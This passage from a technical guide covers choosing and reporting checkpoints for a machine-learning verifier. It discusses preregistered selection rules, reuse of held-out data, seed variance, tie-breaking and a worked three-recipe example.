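| Seed 303 | 80 | 0.21377 | 0.20649 |

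Validation scores predicted the deployment order poorly. The correlation across the four runs was 0.09, though four runs are too few to show that validation is useless in general.

Taking the best epoch of the original run selects the shipped checkpoint, while taking the best epoch of any run selects one from seed 303. The developers could have used the second rule only if they had adopted it before seeing the deployment scores.

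Keeping to the original rule lowered the score only slightly. The shipped checkpoint scored 0.0030 below seed 303 but 0.0137 above the model without the last training stage. Seed 303's lead is also about what chance would produce. On average, the best of four interchangeable runs scores 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.2065, the score seed 303 got. Seed 303 may still be the better model, but showing that would require new recordings.

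### What the rule has to settle

A complete rule leads two people with the same scores to the same checkpoint. It has to settle at least these points:

| Decision | What can happen if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Which recipes compete, and with how many seeds | The developer adds runs until a favourite wins |
| Stopping point | Ten checkpoints per run compete instead of one |
| Source families | A family on which the favourite does badly turns out to be "unrepresentative" |
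| Metric and threshold | Accuracy and AUROC favour different candidates |
| Weights of families and benchmarks | Several candidates can each win under some weighting |
| Veto margins | The margin settles just beyond the favourite's shortfall |
| Ties | A trivial lead counts for one recipe and not for another |
| Crashed runs | Failed runs disappear from the record |
| No candidate passes | The developer relaxes the vetoes until one does |

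Crashed runs can change the result more than any other item. Discarding the failed run of the invented recipe A from the first section raises that recipe's mean from 0.83 to 0.90, above recipe B's 0.84. Wang and colleagues give each method 100 attempts and count a program that doesn't run as an attempt, but not a timeout in the connection to the language model. The equivalent for a verifier is to repeat a run after a hardware failure, but to count a run that diverges as a failure of its recipe.

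A selection rule with a tie-breaker should specify how small a difference counts as a tie. In *Verifiable Memory*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to manage an agent's memory. In the first training stage, if two checkpoints were equally accurate in choosing memory operations, they took the one that produced fewer invalid operations. Their development set had 4,000 examples, so exact ties were probably rare. Treating small differences in accuracy as ties would give the second measure more influence.

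A rule that covers all these points can fit in six lines:

1. The candidates are the last checkpoints of 15 runs: recipes A, B and C, each with seeds 1 to 5. Repeat a run only after a hardware failure.
2. Score each run by its AUROC on four named held-out families, weighted equally. A run that diverges scores 0.50, and any run below 0.70 counts as failed.
3. Drop every recipe with two or more failed runs. Of the rest, choose the one with the highest mean over its five runs.
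4. If other recipes have means within 0.01 of the highest, choose the one of these with the best worst seed.
5. Within that recipe, take the highest-scoring run that is no more than 3 points less accurate than the current verifier on our private benchmark.
6. If no recipe or run passes, keep the current verifier. Otherwise, score the chosen checkpoint once on the final test set and report the result.

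The rule should also include reasons for its numbers. With five runs per recipe and a seed spread of 0.016, the standard error of the difference between two recipes' means is √(2 × 0.016²/5), or about 0.01. Line 4 therefore treats a lead of up to one standard error as a tie. A developer who will never retrain could skip lines 3 and 4 and apply line 5 to all fifteen runs.

Writing the rule as a short program and running it on invented scores, including a case where no checkpoint passes, quickly exposes gaps in the wording. These gaps can be fixed freely while the real scores are still unknown.

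### Private records, frozen protocols and public registration

The simplest way to commit to a rule is to keep a private dated record, such as a text file saved before scoring begins. Developers can check their memory against it, which helps because people easily come to believe they always meant to use the measure that worked. This is enough for most internal choices, but it proves little to outsiders, who can't tell whether the file is the only one or when someone last edited it.

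A frozen protocol also fixes the data splits, the scoring code and the software versions. Zaveri's test of a domain-aware rule and the second experiment by Chang and colleagues both used such a protocol. The neural-recording team drew its 279 test clips with a fixed random seed before evaluation, so every model was tested on the same clips in the same order. Its code release lists which checkpoint the team shipped for each training stage and how the team chose it.

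Public preregistration means depositing the plan with an outside registry, which dates it, before the results exist. Researchers who test explanatory theories have used it for years, and Hofman and colleagues propose it for predictive models in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). They hope it will reduce leaks from the test set and decisions that depend on the data. It works only if researchers report every analysis they registered and every departure from the plan.

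Registration matters most when readers would otherwise have to rely on trust. Sun and colleagues, for example, measure how many tokens their agent needs to reach a 40% success rate. They chose this target from validation results and say they fixed it before testing. A registered plan would let readers confirm this. A company that wants to keep its plans secret can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule and release the text later.

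### How repeated use wears out a labelled set

Fixing the candidates in advance also keeps the statistics simple. If a developer names k verifiers before seeing any scores and tests them all on n examples, Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the worst-family rule, limits the chance of any accuracy score being off by more than ε to

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 150 candidates and 400 examples, all the scores are within 10.4 points of their true values with 95% probability. With 1,500 candidates, the margin widens only to 11.7 points.

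The bound no longer holds once earlier scores influence later candidates. As an extreme example, suppose a developer makes 100 verifiers that accept or reject at random, scores them on 400 outputs and reverses the verdicts of any that score below 50%. Each is now right about 52% of the time on those outputs by luck, and the best one about 57%. A majority vote of all 100 scores about 65% on the same outputs, but it will still be right only half the time on new ones. A developer who keeps every small change that raised the selection score accumulates chance gains in the same way, without intending to.

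Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied how to reuse a test set safely in this situation. One of their arguments is based on the number of possible answer sequences. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences, so a developer who always reacts to the same answers in the same way can end up with at most 1,024 different verifiers. Applying the bound to all of them gives a margin of 11.5 points with 400 examples. Ten exact scores can come in up to 401¹⁰ sequences, which increases the margin to 28 points. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are much smaller, but they show why a test set is safer to reuse when the feedback is coarse.

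With the SparseValidate method, a developer can ask yes-or-no questions about a protected set, such as whether a verifier is at least 80% accurate on it. If nearly all the questions get the expected answer, the answers together reveal little about the set.

Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the protected set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the protected-set average with random noise added. It can support a very large number of checks as long as few candidates overfit. Thresholdout is a poor fit for fine-tuned verifiers because they often score much higher on their training examples than on new ones, so almost every check would exceed the threshold and reduce the number of checks left.

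The guarantees are also loose for small sets. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an error margin for Thresholdout of at least T/√β, where T is the threshold and β is the accepted chance of error. With a threshold of 2 points and β = 5%, the margin is at least 8.9 points for any number of examples.

### The Ladder

Machine-learning contests have the same problem, because entrants repeatedly submit predictions, see their scores on a leaderboard and adjust their models. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that hides small improvements. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the step is 1 point and an entrant's best published accuracy is 82%, the leaderboard still shows 82% after a submission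 that scores 82.6%, but shows 83% after one that scores 83.4%.

The published score can rise only a limited number of times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little information. In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard, like the one the contest company Kaggle uses, grows with the square root. Blum and Hardt tested both with an attack designed to inflate scores. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias.

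The Ladder's formal guarantee needs far more data than most verifier developers have. For 150 submissions and a step of 2 points, it requires about 108,000 labelled examples to keep the best published score within 7 points of the truth with 95% probability. A follow-up, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), shows that the requirement also grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant has. Five colleagues who each tune a verifier against the same selection set, and share what they learn, are in much the same position as one entrant with five accounts.

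A small team can still use this idea by having one person keep the labels and tell the others only when a checkpoint beats the current best by an agreed margin.

### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

In practice, contest entrants seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. Kaggle splits its test data into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the submissions to one Kaggle contest, and the public scores were generally within the expected statistical error. Their Ladder algorithm would have produced almost the same ranking.

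Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison across more than a hundred Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had used the public scores repeatedly. This is the strongest evidence that a test set can be used more than once without always becoming unreliable. Entrants don't deliberately try to exploit the test set, and their models tend to make similar errors, so their scores differ less by chance.

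The size of the test set probably matters more for verifiers. In the earlier example of 150 equally good candidates, the top score was 5.3 points too high on 400 examples, but it would be only 1.1 points too high on 10,000. A sweep scored on a few hundred outputs is therefore closer to Lu and Yan's anomaly detectors than to a contest with a large test set. More than half of the detectors' apparent gain from choosing a checkpoint disappeared on other data. A verifier developer with tens of thousands of independent labelled outputs can worry much less about an inflated top score.

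The worst-case theory of adaptive overfitting doesn't describe a single sweep very well. If all 150 candidates exist before anyone sees a score, the choice among them isn't adaptive, and the only bias is ordinary selection optimism, which is the tendency of the highest score to overstate that checkpoint's true performance. Adaptive overfitting begins when the developer uses the first sweep's results to design a second sweep and scores it on the same selection set.

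### When the fixed rule is a bad one

A rule fixed before the results are seen can still be a bad rule. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* points out that researchers can preregister an unrepresentative dataset or a metric that poorly reflects success in deployment. Zaveri's frozen rule chose no better than ordinary validation, though freezing it made that result easier to believe.

The medical simulators show that a fixed score can mislead. For one heart defect, SimAuthor's selected program did much better than the starting program on the score used in the search, even on recordings kept out of the search. But on a separate measure based on a pretrained audio model, it scored 0.204, below the starting program's 0.317. Another program from the same run scored 0.789 on that measure, though it was picked in hindsight as the best of 100. Nobody knows which measure is closer to what a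 doctor would hear. On the three other conditions tested this way, the selected program beat the starting one on both measures.

Developers can catch some bad metrics before committing to them. The neural-recording team considered using a single combined score to choose one component of its model. To test the score, the team replaced the component's output with the true answer, and the score got worse by 0.0127. The team dropped the score because a perfect component should have scored best. Developers can test a verifier metric in the same way by scoring the true labels as if they were a candidate's verdicts, along with a few useless candidates, such as one that accepts everything or one that prefers longer answers. The true labels should score best, and the useless candidates should score badly.

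Some problems with a selection rule appear only after training starts. In another experiment, the same team added a penalty whose weight rose late in training. The penalty lowered the validation score, so the usual rule picked a checkpoint from just three epochs after the penalty began, before it had visibly changed the model. At that checkpoint, the penalty would have looked harmless. The team instead measured its effect at the final checkpoint, where the validation score had fallen by 28%, and explained why they had departed from the rule.

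### Changing the rule openly

The risk of amending the rule depends on what the developer has already seen. A change made before any scores exist needs only a new date. A later change made for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as a corrupted file, is also fairly safe if it applies to every candidate. The developer should then rescore all the candidates, because old and new scores may not be comparable. When the neural-recording team doubled the number of validation batches, one of its measures shifted by 0.036 for the same checkpoint, so the team never compared numbers across protocols.

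Discovering a problem doesn't always require a change. The same team found three pairs of duplicates among its 31 recordings. It checked that no segment was in the training data of one copy and the test data of the other, then kept all 31 recordings and disclosed the duplication.

Amendments to the rule are risky when the scores prompt them. Suppose the rule above selects a checkpoint from recipe B, and the developer then notices that this checkpoint rejects nearly every correct answer written in French. Ignoring this would be foolish, even though the rule has no veto based on French answers. If the developer amends the rule, they should record the date, the old and new wording, the reason, which scores were already known, and which checkpoint the original rule selected, so that readers can see what the amendment changed. Any result under the new rule is exploratory until it has passed a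 test on fresh data.

That test can use few labels, since only the outputs on which the two checkpoints disagree need them. If they disagree on 8% of 800 new outputs, the test needs 64 labels. For the French problem, the new outputs should include enough French answers to show whether the replacement does better on them. If the developer has no fresh data and can't collect any, it is safer to use the original choice with a warning about French, or to keep the current verifier until new data arrive.

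## A worked selection with three recipes and fifteen runs

The team and numbers in this example are invented. The team uses a verifier that accepts or rejects worked solutions to maths problems, and wants a better one. It has trained three recipes, A, B and C, with five seeds each. It will deploy one checkpoint now and may run the winning recipe again later.

The team has labelled solutions from five source families that are not in any recipe's training data. Each family pairs one dataset with one generator and contains 1,000 solutions to different problems, half of them correct. The team uses four families for selection and the fifth for the final test. The selection score is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four families, in percent.

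Before scoring anything, the team writes down a rule:

1. Score the last checkpoint of every run. A run below 80 counts as failed, but its score stays in the averages.
2. Find the recipe with the highest mean. A recipe ties with this leader if the gap between their means is no more than one standard error of the difference. Among the leader and any recipes tied with it, choose the one with the highest worst seed.
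3. Take the seed 1 run of that recipe or, if it failed, the next seed that passed.
4. Reject the checkpoint if it scores more than 2 points below the verifier in use on the secondary benchmark. Then try the tied recipe with the next-highest worst seed. If none passes, keep the verifier in use.
5. Score the chosen checkpoint once on the fifth family.

Scoring only the last checkpoint of each run probably loses little accuracy. In Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the best checkpoint in hindsight was on average only 0.97 points more accurate than the last.

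### The scores

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs, highest first | 91, 84, 83, 82, 70 | 86, 85, 84, 84, 81 | 89, 88, 86, 85, 77 | |
| Peak score | 91 | 86 | 89 | A |
| Mean | 82.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | C |
| Worst seed | 70 | 81 | 77 | B |
| Seed spread | 7.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 74.4 | 82.1 | 80.3 | B |
| Means on families 1 to 4 | 86, 84, 82, 76 | 88, 86, 84, 78 | 91, 90, 89, 70 | |
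| Worst family | 76 | 78 | 70 | B |
| Runs below 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

B is ahead in most rows, but the rows aren't independent evidence. The worst seed, the spread, the mean minus one standard deviation and the failure count all depend heavily on the same two low runs, A's 70 and C's 77.

A's best checkpoint scored 91 on 4,000 solutions, with a standard error of about half a point. Luck in the choice of test examples therefore explains little of the score, and the checkpoint is good on these four families. But it is a poor guide to the recipe, whose other four runs average 79.8.

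B has no failed runs with the performance bar at 80, but with the bar at 82, each recipe would have one. Choi and colleagues found that moving the bar changed the number of failures much more for one of their hallucination detectors, RoBERTa-base trained on 500 examples. None of its 59 runs fell below a bar of 0.50, but 24 fell below 0.55 and 46 below 0.70. At 90% confidence, B's failure rate with the bar at 80 could still be as high as 37%, and A's and C's as high as 58%.

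### Is C better than B?

C's mean is 1.0 point higher. To find the standard error of that gap, the team divides each recipe's variance by its number of runs, adds the results and takes the square root:

√(4.74²/5 + 1.87²/5) = √(4.5 + 0.7) = 2.3 points

The variances are estimated from five runs each, so a 95% interval must extend more than the usual 1.96 standard errors each way. Knopov and Shvai (2026) use Welch's method, which allows for this and for unequal spreads, in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. Here it gives a multiplier of about 2.5 and an interval from −4.8 to 6.8. The data are compatible with C being much better or much worse than B.

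They don't show that the recipes are equally good, either. Suppose the team considers a gap of less than 2 points negligible. In an equivalence test, the team can conclude that the true gap is that small only if the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2, but the interval runs from −3.6 to 5.6. Knopov and Shvai had the same problem comparing two ways of training an image model, whose mean AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. With two runs per method, the chance of showing equivalence within 0.01 was about 3%. They would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

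An 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gap between B and C would require about 200 runs of each. Larger gaps require far fewer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that 16 runs per recipe are enough for a 5-point gap, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Those figures imply a spread across seeds of about 5 points, close to C's.

Extra runs can settle a comparison when the difference is large. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) could not distinguish a new training method from its four baselines with five seeds in a noisy test environment, but distinguished it from all four with fifteen. In a simulation based on the original five seeds, the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in worst-case results was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

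The standard error of 2.3 points reflects the variation expected if the team repeated the training and scored the new runs on the same four families. It doesn't account for variation between families. C leads B by 3, 4 and 5 points on the first three families and trails by 8 on the fourth. If these four gaps are treated as a random sample, their average has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the results are weak evidence about which recipe would do better on a fifth family.

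### A weak family or a bad run

C has one low-scoring run and one family with a low mean, and the table doesn't show whether the run caused the low mean. Suppose the run that scored 77 matched the recipe's averages of 91, 90 and 89 on the first three families. Then it would have scored 38 on the fourth, and the other four runs would have averaged 78 there, the same as B. C's low family mean would be entirely due to one failed run.

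The team therefore looks at the individual scores. On family 4, C's runs scored 74, 73, 71, 70 and 62, all below B's average of 78. The weakness comes from the recipe, and another seed is unlikely to fix it. The run that scored 77 overall was also worse than the others on the first three families, where it averaged 82.

### Applying the rule

C has the highest mean. B is 1.0 point behind, within the standard error of 2.3, so it ties with C. A is 3.0 points behind, but the standard error of its gap to C is 4.0, so it ties too. B is the choice under the rule because its worst seed scores 81, compared with 77 for C and 70 for A.

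A's inclusion shows a flaw in the rule. The more a recipe's runs vary, the larger the standard error and the more easily the recipe ties with the leader. The worst-seed step removes A here, but with a fixed margin of 2 points, A would have been excluded from the start and B would still have been selected.

The exact width of the tie band doesn't matter here, because C would win only if the band were narrower than 0.44 standard errors. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that one standard error is a convention, and that a one-sided test at the 5% level would use about 1.6. B wins at either width.

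The band comes from the one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984 for choosing the size of a decision tree. It takes the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. Its record is mixed:

- In *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026), it recovered the model that had generated the data in 184 of 200 simulated datasets. Choosing the highest score recovered one of the four models in only 46% of its datasets.
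- *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) found that it usually helped to identify the right variables in a regression but often made predictions worse. The standard error from cross-validation could also be wrong by 50–100%.
- *Local Epochs, Averaging, and Variable Selection in Federated Lasso* (2026) tested it on regressions with data spread over several sites. For one method, it raised the F1 for finding the right variables from 0.268 to 0.496 in the main scenario, although prediction error also rose. When the signal was weak, it chose a model with no variables at all in 98% of cases.

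None of these studies tests the team's version, which favors a steadier recipe rather than a simpler model. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) comes closer. Its rule keeps the checkpoints that are accurate enough, then ranks them by how reliable their probabilities are. According to the paper, results on the data used to develop the rule don't establish that the combined ranking is superior.

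Choosing B over C lowers estimated mean accuracy by 1 point and raises the worst seed's accuracy by 4 points. The choice depends on a single run of C, which scored 77. Without that run, C's mean would be 87.0, its lead over B would be 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.2, and the rule would choose C. The team therefore has to keep the run in the record.

### The checkpoint, the veto and the final test

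B's seed 1 run scored 84. Bethard objects to using one fixed seed because leaving the seed untuned underestimates what a model can achieve. Here the fixed seed loses about 2 points, since B's best run scored 86 and the selection set is large enough for most of that lead to be real on these families. The team accepts the loss because it may run B again. A run chosen without regard to its rank is more typical of the recipe, so its final test also gives some idea of how another run would do on a new family. A team that only wants the checkpoint would do better with the run that scored 86.

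The secondary benchmark contains 1,000 solutions with the right final answer, half of which reach it by faulty reasoning. The verifier in use scores 81.0, so the veto applies below 79.0. B's checkpoint scores 80.2 and passes.

A veto can also remove the highest-scoring checkpoint. In one run from *Turbo Harness* (2026), which trains a model to edit the set-up around a coding agent, the step-60 checkpoint had the highest validation pass rate, at 52.5%. The developers excluded it because the model's choices had become nearly deterministic, a sign of collapsed training. They used the step-10 checkpoint, at 49.5%, and disclosed the exclusion as part of their selection rule.

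The team opens the fifth family. The checkpoint accepts 425 of the 500 correct solutions and rejects 390 of the 500 wrong ones, an accuracy of 81.5% (95% interval 79.1 to 83.9). The verifier in use scores 78.0% on the same solutions. The two verifiers disagree on 115 solutions, and the new one is right on 75 of these, so it leads by 3.5 points (95% interval 1.4 to 5.6).

The final score is 2.5 points below the checkpoint's selection score of 84. Variation between families could explain this gap without selection optimism, because B's means on the four selection families range from 78 to 88.

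### The report

Published models rarely come with this much information. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of widely downloaded fine-tuned language models in October 2026. In a random sample of 198 documents, 144 gave evaluation scores, but only three gave results from more than one training run. None stated how often training failed. The team's report can be short and still include all of this:

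We chose the last checkpoint of recipe B, seed 1, from 15 runs of three recipes. We fixed the selection rule before scoring any run and followed it without changes. The scores of all 15 runs are attached. On four source families kept out of training, B's five runs scored 86, 85, 84, 84 and 81, with a mean of 84.0. Recipe C had a higher mean, 85.0, but the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, so we don't know which is better on average. We preferred B because its worst run scored 81 and C's scored 77. On a fifth family, used once, the chosen checkpoint judged 81.5% of 1,000 solutions correctly (95% interval 79.1 to 83.9), compared with 78.0% for the previous verifier. It accepted 22% of wrong solutions and rejected 15% of correct ones. On solutions with a right answer but possibly faulty reasoning, it scored 80.2%, compared with 81.0% for the previous verifier. None of B's five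 runs fell below our bar of 80, but with so few runs, the rate of falling below it could be as high as 37% (90% confidence), so anyone who retrains this recipe should test the result before using it.

### If the team needs one checkpoint and can test it heavily

If the team will never retrain, failed runs don't matter, and the team can skip the steps that compare recipes. It takes the best run of each recipe and labels 2,000 new solutions, half of them correct, from the setting where the verifier will be used.

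| Checkpoint | Selection score | Accuracy on fresh solutions | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best | 91 | 89% | 14% | 8% |
| B's best | 86 | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| C's best | 89 | 87% | 9% | 17% |

B drops out because A's checkpoint makes fewer errors of both kinds. The choice between A and C depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If correct and wrong solutions are equally common in use, C is better only when accepting a wrong solution does more than 9/5 (1.8) times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Otherwise the team should use A's checkpoint, even though A is the recipe it would least like to run again. The secondary benchmark and the final test still apply.

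Heavy testing can also uncover errors that choosing a different checkpoint would not fix. The olympiad system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* accepted two wrong proofs in its audit of 300. All three checkpoints tested as verifiers had given both proofs full marks in all eight judgments.

### If the team retrains every month

If the team uses each month's run without checking it, B remains the best choice. But its five clean runs are too few, so the team should make at least 22 new ones. If none of the new runs falls below 80, the upper limit on the failure rate drops to 10%. That may still be too high for unchecked use, because a recipe that fails 10% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one failure in twelve months (1 − 0.9¹²).

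Choi and colleagues calculate that a recipe needs 22 runs for an 80% chance of meeting the 10% limit if its true failure rate is 1%, 65 runs if the rate is 3%, and 128 if it is 5%. The team should choose the number of runs before starting.

If the team instead scores every new run on the held-out families and retrains after a failure, C may be the better choice. Its four passing runs average 87, compared with 84 for B. If one run in five fails, C needs an average of 1.25 runs a month, so the team gains 3 points in exchange for a quarter of an extra run a month.

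However, the average does not show that C is weak on family 4. C's passing runs average 92 on families 1 to 3, against 86 for B, but only 72 on family 4, against 78 for B. With a monthly check, C is therefore better as long as fewer than half of the solutions resemble family 4.

Either way, Choi and colleagues suggest that whoever retrains a model should record who set the performance threshold and the acceptable failure rate, and who accepted the risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for retraining a medical device's model in advance, including the criteria each new version must meet. Choi and colleagues propose adding a limit on how often a run may fail to meet those criteria.

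### If the team can afford only three runs

If the team had only three runs, it could train each recipe once and take the highest scorer, but this is an unreliable way to choose a recipe. Drawing one run at random from each recipe's five, C would score highest 58% of the time, A 23% and B 19%, with ties shared equally.

This plan is a better way to get a checkpoint. The winner would score 87.4 on average. Picking one recipe at random, running it three times and keeping the best run would average almost the same, 87.3. A team that needs one verifier can therefore use either plan, test the winner on fresh data and make no claim about which recipe is best.

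A team that will retrain should choose a recipe on other grounds, such as its record on similar data, and give it all three runs. Three runs can show that a recipe fails often, but even if none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 54% at 90% confidence. They also give only a rough estimate of the seed spread. For the three Greek-language runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the 95% interval for the spread was 2.3 to 27.7 points. Those runs were still useful, because they overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down from single runs.

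Three runs of each recipe would help only a little. If the team randomly drew three of each recipe's five scores, B would have the highest worst-seed score 46% of the time, C 40% and A 14%. With so few runs, the team should drop the worst-seed step, choose the recipe by its mean and its results on each family, and report that the ranking of the recipes is uncertain.
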